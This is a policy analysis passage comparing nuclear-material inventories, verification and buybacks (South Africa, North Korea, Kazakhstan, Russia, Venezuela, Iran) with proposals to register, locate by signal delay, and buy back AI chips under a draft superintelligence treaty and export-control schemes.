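The team then compared records that would have been hard to falsify together, including electricity use, equipment running times, and registers of what went in and came out. These records were consistent with each other and with declared production over the plant's 15-year life. The agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many from the mid-1970s had survived. The electricity data began in 1980, so they missed the HEU production from January 1978 to August 1979.

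Inspectors visited every site they asked to see in South Africa, including a military target range in the Kalahari Desert. South Africa did not identify the foreign suppliers of uranium it had imported without inspection, so the inspectors could not examine the shipping documents. The inspectors reported finding no evidence of missing material, a more cautious conclusion than saying the inventory was complete.

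On March 24, 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had developed and then destroyed a small nuclear arsenal. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, three safeguards officials, wrote in 1995 that this complicated the IAEA's work. The agency added weapons experts to its team and widened the investigation to include the former weapons program.

The treaty had not required South Africa to disclose past weapons work. Waldo Stumpf, head of the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, said the government had feared confrontational inspections if it revealed the arsenal sooner. But inspectors had already become suspicious because the country had so much weapons-grade uranium metal.

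The announcement was consistent with the inventory, since South Africa had taken the uranium out of the weapons and declared it. But it showed that an accurate list of material can reveal little about how the material was used. Inspectors who visited the Kalahari range in 1992 found no evidence of nuclear tests. None had taken place, but South Africa had drilled shafts there to prepare for them.

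Checking South Africa's whole stock of nuclear material also took longer than checking the weapons material. Work on the completeness of low-enriched uranium production continued after the IAEA reported on the weapons program in September 1993, according to Heinonen (2014) in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

### Samples from North Korea

North Korea declared a small amount of plutonium, the other main weapons material, along with liquid waste from producing it. It said that both came from a single operation in 1990 to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, according to the IAEA. Inspectors could test this because:

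1. Used fuel contains several isotopes of plutonium, in proportions that depend on how long the fuel was in the reactor.
2. Chemical separation leaves traces of plutonium in the waste, in the same proportions.
3. Plutonium and waste from the same operation should therefore match.

North Korea's declaration did not match inspectors' findings, which suggested that the country had more plutonium than it had declared, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. The mismatch could not show how much more, and inspectors hoped to learn that from any waste stored elsewhere.

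The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two structures that were not in North Korea's initial report. According to a United Nations account, both looked like nuclear waste stores, and North Korea had planted trees to disguise them. At a meeting that began on November 30, 1992, IAEA head Hans Blix asked to visit both sites and take samples. By the IAEA's account, North Korean officials replied that taking samples would not be "normal" on such a visit.

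North Korea later refused access, saying the buildings were military. Blix formally requested access on February 9, 1993, and reported that the agency could not confirm that the declaration was correct and complete. The IAEA's governing board backed him on February 25. The next month, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

Inspectors found discrepancies in both South Africa and North Korea, so the discrepancies alone do not explain why the two investigations ended so differently. South Africa gave inspectors the records and access they needed to look for an innocent explanation, while North Korea refused access to the places where they might have found one. But South Africa had already given up its weapons and wanted others to believe it, so its cooperation is weak evidence of how a government that still wants to keep what it is hiding would behave.

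These cases, along with the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program in 1991, changed the inspection system. In March 1995 the IAEA's board confirmed that safeguards should verify that declarations are both correct and complete (IAEA 2013). The Additional Protocol, a model agreement approved in 1997, requires countries that adopt it to declare more and gives inspectors more legal authority to look for undeclared activities.

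A new government can also disclose nuclear material that its predecessor kept secret. Syria's new leaders had little reason to protect the secrets of President Bashar al-Assad, who fell in late 2024. In August 2026, the IAEA said it had gained access to an undisclosed site in Syria after the new government told the agency about it. The nuclear material found there will stay in Syria under IAEA safeguards, according to Reuters' *Nuclear material found in Syria will remain in the country, minister says* (2026).

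### Purchases from Kazakhstan and Russia

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium remained at a metal plant in eastern Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan had no use for it and agreed to sell it to the United States, in an operation called Project Sapphire. A US team of about 30 people spent roughly six weeks packing the uranium. In November 1994, military aircraft flew it to Delaware, and trucks took it to Tennessee. Published figures for the payment vary, but many are around $25 million in cash and aid, or roughly $40,000 per kilogram.

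Project Sapphire removed all the highly enriched uranium (HEU) from one site in Kazakhstan, but more remained at the country's Institute of Nuclear Physics. The United States later helped remove or dilute more than 200 kg of it, according to The Times of Central Asia. If the institute already had all of that in 1994, the Sapphire purchase covered at most three quarters of the HEU at the two sites.

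The Russian purchase was more than 800 times as large. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of HEU from its weapons program into power-station fuel and sold the fuel to the United States over the next 20 years. The amount of weaker uranium needed to dilute each kilogram is

(H − P) ÷ (P − B)

where H is the enrichment of the weapons uranium, P that of the finished fuel and B that of the uranium used for dilution. With typical values of 90%, 4.4% and 1.5%, each kilogram needs about 29.5 kg and produces about 30.5 kg of fuel. Returning that fuel to weapons grade would require an enrichment plant.

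Russia received about $17 billion, or $34,000 per kilogram of HEU. From 1999, it also received natural uranium to replace what would otherwise have gone into making the fuel. A US company bought the fuel and resold it to power companies, so electricity customers paid for most of the program. For years the fuel supplied about a tenth of US electricity.

Russia still had roughly 550 to 800 tonnes of HEU afterward, according to independent estimates, which implies that the purchase covered between 38% and 48% of its stock before the sale. The United States could observe the dilution at Russian plants but had no verified inventory of everything Russia owned, so it could be fairly sure that 500 tonnes had gone without knowing how much was left.

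### Returning reactor fuel and replacing it

Many research reactors from the 1960s and 1970s ran on highly enriched uranium (HEU), most of it supplied by the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia have since taken back much of this fuel. Owners usually needed something in return, because a reactor cannot run without fuel.

US and Kazakh engineers solved this problem in Kazakhstan by developing a denser low-enriched fuel that made the institute's reactor more capable than before. The old fuel went back to Russia. Uzbekistan also received help converting a research reactor. After Uzbekistan's last HEU left for Russia in 2015, the IAEA planned to help dismantle a second facility with American and British support, according to Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA Partnership Successfully Removes All Remaining HEU From Uzbekistan*.

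Replacing reactor fuel can take a long time when no suitable alternative exists. In late 2025, Kyoto University finished converting a research facility with three reactor cores to lower-enriched fuel after about ten years of joint work. According to the US National Nuclear Security Administration's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025), two of the cores needed a new uranium-molybdenum fuel. A Korean institute turned the alloy into powder, and a French company pressed and coated it.

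The university had paused operations in 2021 and was still waiting for the regulator's approval to restart when NNSA announced the conversion. It therefore went several years without a working facility despite the new fuel. Japan had sent all the facility's HEU to the United States as part of a 45 kg return, according to NNSA's *45 kilograms of highly enriched uranium safely removed from Japan*.

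Some countries dilute their HEU at home instead of sending it abroad. Norway and the United States planned to start doing this with Norwegian material by the end of 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Diluting it at home avoids a long shipment and lets the government keep the diluted uranium.

World Nuclear News' *Joint effort sees research reactor fuel removed from Venezuela* reports that, by the IAEA's count, 111 research reactors and isotope production facilities have converted or shut down, and more than 6,930 kg of HEU has been returned to its suppliers or dealt with in other ways. NNSA (2026) gives a total of more than 7,350 kg since 1996, but that includes plutonium. Neither total comes with an estimate of how much HEU remains at civilian sites, so neither shows what share of the material has been dealt with.

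| Program | Quantity | Time taken | What the owner received | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, metal plant, 1994 | About 600 kg | About six weeks of packing | About $25 million in cash and aid | Research reactor fuel at another site |
| Russia, 1993–2013 | 500 tonnes | 20 years | About $17 billion, plus natural uranium | Roughly 550 to 800 tonnes |
| Kazakhstan, Institute of Nuclear Physics | More than 200 kg | About two decades of cooperation | Better reactor fuel | No HEU at the institute |
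| Japan, Kyoto University | Part of a 45 kg return | About ten years to develop and install new fuel | New fuel for three cores | No HEU at the facility |
| Venezuela, 2026 | 13.5 kg | Less than six weeks from first site visit to removal from the reactor | Disposal | No enriched uranium |

### Removals and a refusal in 2026

Venezuela shut down its only research reactor in 1991. The United States took back 54 American fuel assemblies in 1998 and two more in 1999, but fuel from the United Kingdom stayed for another 27 years, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026). A program that accepts only its own country's fuel can remove all of that fuel and still leave highly enriched uranium (HEU) at the site.

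The 2026 removal operation took months instead of years, as NNSA said. It followed a visit by the US energy secretary in February and ended when the fuel reached the United States in early May. But the fuel had been surplus for 35 years. The security benefit was modest because the uranium was only just above the 20% threshold and contained about 2.7 kg of uranium-235, roughly a tenth of the IAEA's planning figure for a weapon.

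In a much larger and partly commercial shipment that spring, Japan sent 1.7 tonnes of uranium from a closed research facility to the United States. *U.S. Secures Largest-Ever HALEU Shipment to Power American Nuclear Industry* (NNSA, 2026) describes it as the largest single international uranium shipment in the agency's history. The uranium was below the 20% threshold but more enriched than ordinary power-station fuel. Power Magazine explains that developers of new reactors need such uranium and have had no commercial US supplier. Venezuela's uranium will also become this type of fuel. Surplus uranium is therefore now worth collecting for its value as fuel, which could make future returns cheaper for the receiving country but lead owners to ask for more.

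Iran has refused to give up its enriched uranium. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. An interim US-Iranian deal in 2026 called for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium, according to *IAEA chief confirms inspections of Iran nuclear sites* (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, 2026). But in November, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council said that not "a single atom" would leave the country, according to *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (RFE/RL, 2026).

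Inspectors have not been able to verify how much of the uranium survived or where it is. If inspections stop, an inventory once known to a tenth of a kilogram can become a rough estimate within months. Two days after the Iranian statement, the IAEA reported that it was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant in 2025 but never let inspectors in, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

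### Uranium purchases as a model for buying computing power

Writers on AI governance often compare chips with uranium, but none seems to have examined these purchases as a model for buying back computing power. The two cases are most alike in how few owners a buyer would have to deal with. The United States could buy 500 tonnes of uranium from one government, and a government that wanted most of the world's AI computing power could start with five American companies.

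Those companies would probably ask for much more than Russia did. At $25,000 per H100 equivalent, their chips would cost about $355 billion, about 20 times the price of the Russian uranium, not counting any payment for lost business. Kazakhstan and Russia were selling surplus material and had diplomatic reasons to agree, whereas the companies are using their chips to make money. The chips smuggled into China would cost far less to buy, but their owners are scattered and hidden.

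Buying chips would also have a shorter-lived benefit than buying uranium. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so 500 tonnes left in storage would have remained dangerous indefinitely, while most chips will be obsolete or broken within about a decade.

Commercial demand helped the Russian program because power companies wanted the diluted fuel, which could not be used in a weapon. A government that bought back chips could likewise resell them to approved data centers, but it would still have to track them because they would be as powerful as before. An exchange may be a better model for owners who need to keep working. The government could replace an old chip with one of similar speed that has the required security features, much as the reactor programs replaced HEU with fuel that was harder to misuse.

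## Proposals and technical tests for a census, retrofit or buyback of AI chips

A draft treaty from November 2025 would give governments 120 days to find and list every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Earlier that year, two researchers proposed a census based on chipmakers' records. Neither proposal is in force. Software can add location checks to some chips already in use, but Nvidia's current tool appears to support them fully only on the company's newest chips. The closest thing to a buyback plan is a short passage in the draft treaty's appendix.

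### A treaty register of chip clusters

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would ban large AI training runs until researchers know how to build far more capable AI safely. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it. Enforcing the ban depends on counting the chips that could be used to violate it, so much of the draft concerns finding existing chips.

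The treaty would cover any set of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips would count as one set if they are in the same place, have fast connections to each other or work together. Memory can be the tighter limit. Ten of Nvidia's H200s have only the computing power of ten H100s, but their combined 1,410 gigabytes of memory exceeds the limit of 1,280.

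The number 16 comes from the treaty's limits on training. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, above which a training run would need approval. They would take two years to reach 10²⁴, above which training would be illegal.

Each government would have 120 days to move these clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. It would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any transfer. Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely.

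Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, and owners could not sell the parts without permission. Otherwise an owner could report 500 chips as scrap, repair them and run them in secret.

A government that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to allow access within 24 hours and accept up to 20 such inspections a year. But the treaty's Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so as written, either country could block an inspection of its own territory.

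The two countries would then have to rely on their intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers. If employees, contractors or suppliers reported hidden chips, governments would have to protect them and their families and offer them asylum. Companies could not use confidentiality agreements to silence whistleblowers.

The 120-day deadline conflicts with a timetable in the draft's appendix, under which officials would register clusters above 10,000 H100 equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Registering smaller clusters could take two years. The slower schedule is more realistic, since Scher and colleagues expect clusters below 100 chips to be difficult to find. But 99 H100s could do an illegal amount of training in about 118 days, so their owner could do this six times in two years.

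Scher and colleagues estimate that officials would still register most chips quickly, because a few huge sites hold so many of them. They assume that cluster sizes follow a standard statistical curve fitted to data on AI supercomputers. Those data are good evidence about large sites but weak evidence about how many chips are in clusters of 50.

### A census from manufacturers' records

Aarne and Petrie's plan for chips with built-in security processors includes a census, which would begin with the records of chipmakers and any existing government registries. They favor a low threshold for registering data center chips. A registry costs little to run, and officials who already know where a chip is can easily add stricter oversight later.

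Inspectors would visit randomly chosen chips to check that the registered owner still had them and was not using them in an unregistered cluster. The chance of catching a cheat is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the share of registered chips that inspectors check and n is the number that have gone missing. Aarne and Petrie use this calculation for tampered chips at a factory, but it works for inventories too. If inspectors check one chip in 1,000, an owner who has secretly sold 1,000 registered chips has a 63% chance of getting caught. For 100 chips the chance is about 10%, and for 5,000 it is over 99%. These figures assume that inspectors choose each chip independently, and a visit that checks a whole rack at once would be less informative. Random checks also cannot find a chip that was never on the register.

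Aarne and Petrie hope that, after the census, manufacturers could recall some chips and retrofit them with security processors. They do not estimate the number of chips or the cost. Scher and colleagues think a retrofit could take one to two years if officials were already tracking the chips, so the census would have to come first. By the time the retrofit was finished, these chips would probably make up a much smaller share of the world's computing power.

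Consumer graphics cards would probably be exempt from Aarne and Petrie's census, even though the best are not dramatically less powerful for AI than data center chips. Recalling cards from gamers would be impractical, and intelligence agencies would probably notice a company or government that collected large numbers of them. The draft treaty has no such exemption, and its limit applies to any hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI.

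Aarne and Petrie expect a census to have very high coverage because a small number of multinational companies own most of the chips. They accept that it could not prove that a government had no secret data center, especially if the government could make companies falsify their records. Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty when they check whether a country's declaration is complete.

Other proposals, such as the registry that Convergence Analysis considered in 2024, would record chips mainly when they move. CNAS recommended in 2025 that companies notify BIS when they export controlled chips or transfer ownership. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends combining a central registry with location checks, which could keep the registry current.

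| Proposal | Who would report | What officials would check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Governments, after requiring reports from owners | Sales records, sites, transfers and destruction | Sets of chips at or below the limit |
| Aarne and Petrie | Chipmakers, from their records | Whether owners still have randomly chosen chips | Consumer cards, and possibly secret state data centers |
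| Convergence Analysis | Manufacturers, then parties to a transfer | Changes of owner | Old chips that never change hands |
| CNAS | Companies that export or transfer controlled chips | Changes of country or owner | Chips that stay with their present owner |

### Working out how many chips are missing

A census produces a useful number only when officials compare it with the number of chips made. The balance is

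unaccounted for = shipped − declared − certified destroyed − in transit

Suppose manufacturers have shipped 1,000,000 H100s. Owners declare 930,000, officials have certified the destruction of 15,000, and 35,000 are in transit or waiting for installation. That leaves 20,000 chips, or 2%, unaccounted for, which could still form clusters large enough to be a concern. The training times below come from Scher and colleagues.

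| Size of each cluster | Clusters that 20,000 H100s could fill | Time for one cluster to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,250 | 2 years |
| 100 | 200 | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 20 | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1.2 days |

Officials cannot determine from the balance which row is right. Two clusters of 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find from their size and power use. At the other extreme, all 20,000 chips could be in sets of 16, which the draft treaty would not require anyone to declare. A lower registration threshold would reduce the number of chips that can legally go undeclared, so any remaining gap would be more suspicious.

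Some of the missing chips may also be scrap. Nobody issued destruction certificates in 2023, so a chip that failed and was recycled then would look the same in the balance as a smuggled one. If 2% of all the chips had been scrapped, that would explain the whole gap.

Errors in the shipping total matter even more, as errors in reported production do for estimates of CFC banks. If the manufacturers' total were wrong by 1% in either direction, the true gap could be anywhere from 10,000 to 30,000 chips. Outside estimates are much too rough to measure a gap of that size. Epoch AI's correction to its Oracle figures changed them by about 1 million H100 equivalents, enough for 1,000 clusters of 1,000 each.

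The "in transit" figure needs its own checks. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into mainland China. That is more chips than Epoch AI's central estimate of all those smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. If officials subtracted such a stockpile without counting it, its owner could remove thousands of chips without changing the balance. Inspectors should therefore count stored chips, and officials should move any that remain "in transit" for longer than about six months to the unaccounted column.

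A balance for one country can also be misleading about where missing chips are. If a Malaysian company bought 10,000 chips and smuggled them to China, Malaysia's accounts would show a gap, while China's could still balance.

### Checking location by software

Location checks could show whether a declared chip is still where its owner says it is. The most promising method relies on the time a signal takes to travel:

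1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back.
3. The server measures the time for the round trip.

The chip can be no farther away than

d = v × t ÷ 2

where v is the speed of the signal and t is the time for the round trip. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometers of distance. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometers, while the nearest part of mainland China is about 2,000 kilometers away. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds shows little, because the chip could be in China or in the next building on a slow connection.

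An owner can delay a signal but cannot make it travel faster than light, so the method is harder to fool than GPS. It is also much less precise. Georgetown's CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An undated briefing with the same title as the IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, gives a median error of under 100 kilometers. Either is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two neighboring data centers.

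The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key. A smuggler could then put the key in an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which would answer promptly while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each GPU by small differences in its hardware instead of by a key. This method recognized GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. Someone would also have to record each chip's fingerprint while its identity was certain, which for old chips would mean during the census.

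Sources disagree about how many existing chips can get location checks. AI Frontiers reports that existing chips would need only a firmware update, and IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. But according to Voltgrid News, which cites Tech Times, Nvidia supports signed reports of a chip's identity only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin models, which excludes the A100, H100 and H200. An update for these older chips may be technically possible, but their owners cannot install one until Nvidia provides it.

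### CSET's comparison with inspections

CSET's researchers judged each way of locating chips by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that only signal-delay checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. Video inspections, mailing chips in for examination, inventory software and GPS fell short on security, among other criteria.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the two methods that passed. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks. This strongly supports delay checks under a wide range of assumptions, but all the scenarios come from one model, so a mistake in its design could affect all of them.

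The result also helps only with chips that can respond to a signal. For an H100 without the necessary software, physical inspection is the only remaining method that meets CSET's criteria. Older installed chips would therefore be the most expensive to check.

Chips in storage cannot respond to delay checks either. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that these checks reveal little while chips are in shipment or in a warehouse. That limit would apply to the stockpile in Hong Kong. She suggests using the checks as a first test and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. A registered chip's failure to respond would be a reason to investigate, but an unregistered smuggled chip would not be on the list of chips expected to respond.

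### Nvidia's software and its position

In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out GPUs to use the tool, so that they could show the results to BIS auditors. Nvidia still checks chips in person at customers' sites as well.

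Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs already in use, so a software retrofit is possible for at least some of the installed base. But even if all of them were B200s, they would equal about 230,000 H100 equivalents, or only roughly 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

The new requirement will raise that share, but it is hard to say by how much. As Voltgrid News points out, Nvidia gave no start date, did not list the models covered and did not explain what would happen to companies that refused. The requirement leaves out the large US cloud companies and will have little effect on a company that doesn't want more Nvidia chips.

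Nvidia has been more cautious about location checks required by law, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes its reluctance to endorse the Chip Security Act. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that at least a basic location check is feasible.

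### Rewards for registering

Lighter export rules could encourage companies to adopt security features. A 2024 RAND report by Kulp and colleagues, which Scher and colleagues cite, looks at technical features that could exempt chips from US export controls. By itself, such an exemption would reward only the sale of new chips. BIS could extend the incentive to existing chips by processing the next order faster for any customer that had registered all the chips it already owned.

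In the earlier example, a new eight-GPU server earns about $120,000 in its first year after running costs, so receiving it three months sooner might be worth roughly $30,000. Declaring an old server costs its owner about $26,000. A company would therefore come out slightly ahead by registering if it orders one new server for each old one, but not if it orders one for every ten, and a company that buys on the gray market needs no license.

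Software updates are another possible incentive. Scher and colleagues suggest combining location tracking with essential security patches, so that owners who refuse tracking don't get the patches. They expect this to work better on individuals than on governments. It could also leave unpatched chips easier to hack, which would be a problem if they run anything important.

### What a buyback would cost

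None of these proposals contains a developed plan for buying back chips. Scher and colleagues suggest in the draft treaty's appendix that governments could buy chips and put them in monitored facilities, or offer benefits such as subsidized electricity to owners who moved their chips there. They do not give a budget, price list or rules on who could sell. They consider these programs most useful for clusters of about 16 to 100 H100s, which are the hardest to find by other means.

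Reliable resale prices are hard to find, so any estimate must be a range. Scher and colleagues put 16 H100s at $500,000, or $31,250 each, compared with about $25,000 each in Epoch AI's cases. The table applies different prices to the 20,000 missing H100s from the census example.

| Price assumption | Price per chip | Cost of 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 chip after three years, losing 30% of its value a year | $8,575 | $170 million |
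| Price in Epoch AI's cases | $25,000 | $500 million |
| Price from Scher and colleagues | $31,250 | $625 million |
| Twice that price, for a gray market with severe shortages | $62,500 | $1.25 billion |

Even the highest figure is small for a government that considers these chips a serious threat. Adverse selection is the harder problem, because the missing chips that turn up may be the ones nobody was using.

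Subsidized storage would be much cheaper. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 6,100 kilowatt-hours in a year of constant use. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, free electricity would cost about $610 a year per chip, or $12 million a year for all 20,000, before cooling. Owners could accept this small benefit because they would keep their chips and the income from them. The subsidy would do little to attract anyone who wanted to keep their work secret.

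Scher and colleagues would also let governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction. This could be one of the more useful parts of the program, because it would account for those chips and keep them away from repair shops. In a city gun buyback, by contrast, a large number of broken guns is a sign of adverse selection.

### Objections from owners and critics

Critics argue that a chip's location reveals little about the threat it poses. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a sound objection to relying on location alone, because a location check cannot show the customer's identity, which BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access addresses. But location checks can still provide useful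 leads, such as a chip that has moved from Singapore to Shenzhen, regardless of who is using it.

Tech Policy Press also considers real-time tracking infeasible at scale. That claim is less convincing now that Nvidia's tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Export enforcement also does not need constant tracking, because a check every week or month would expose most diversions.

Nvidia has said it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware" in its chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill forbids such features. But the passage it quotes says only that the bill should not be read as requiring features that hinder a chip, such as a kill switch, so a manufacturer could still add one voluntarily. A delay check does not need to hinder the chip, which only has to answer a message, but any new firmware could contain a flaw that hackers exploit.

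A register of chips would be sensitive too, because it would show thieves and foreign militaries where to find the chips. The largest data centers are hard to hide anyway, so the additional risk falls mainly on smaller owners. Governments could reduce it by publishing only totals and giving inspectors access to one site's records at a time, but the draft treaty would still require that the United States and China receive everything other countries declared.

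Cost is a stronger objection to inspections than to a register. Avellar says BIS is short of money and relies on outdated technology, and thinks a requested 2027 budget of $450 million would not fully close the gap. She suggests BIS could accredit private auditors to do some of the work. These auditors would need protection from pressure by the companies paying them.

Owners' fear of losing their chips is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues say that bringing chips together in declared facilities would make it easier to disable them if a country broke the treaty. An owner who registers chips therefore helps create the means of shutting them down, a concern similar to gun owners' fear that a register will lead to confiscation. The draft lets private owners keep their property, and the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use. These protections would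 reassure owners more if the treaty also required governments to pay a stated price for chips they later disabled, including chips whose owners had followed every rule.
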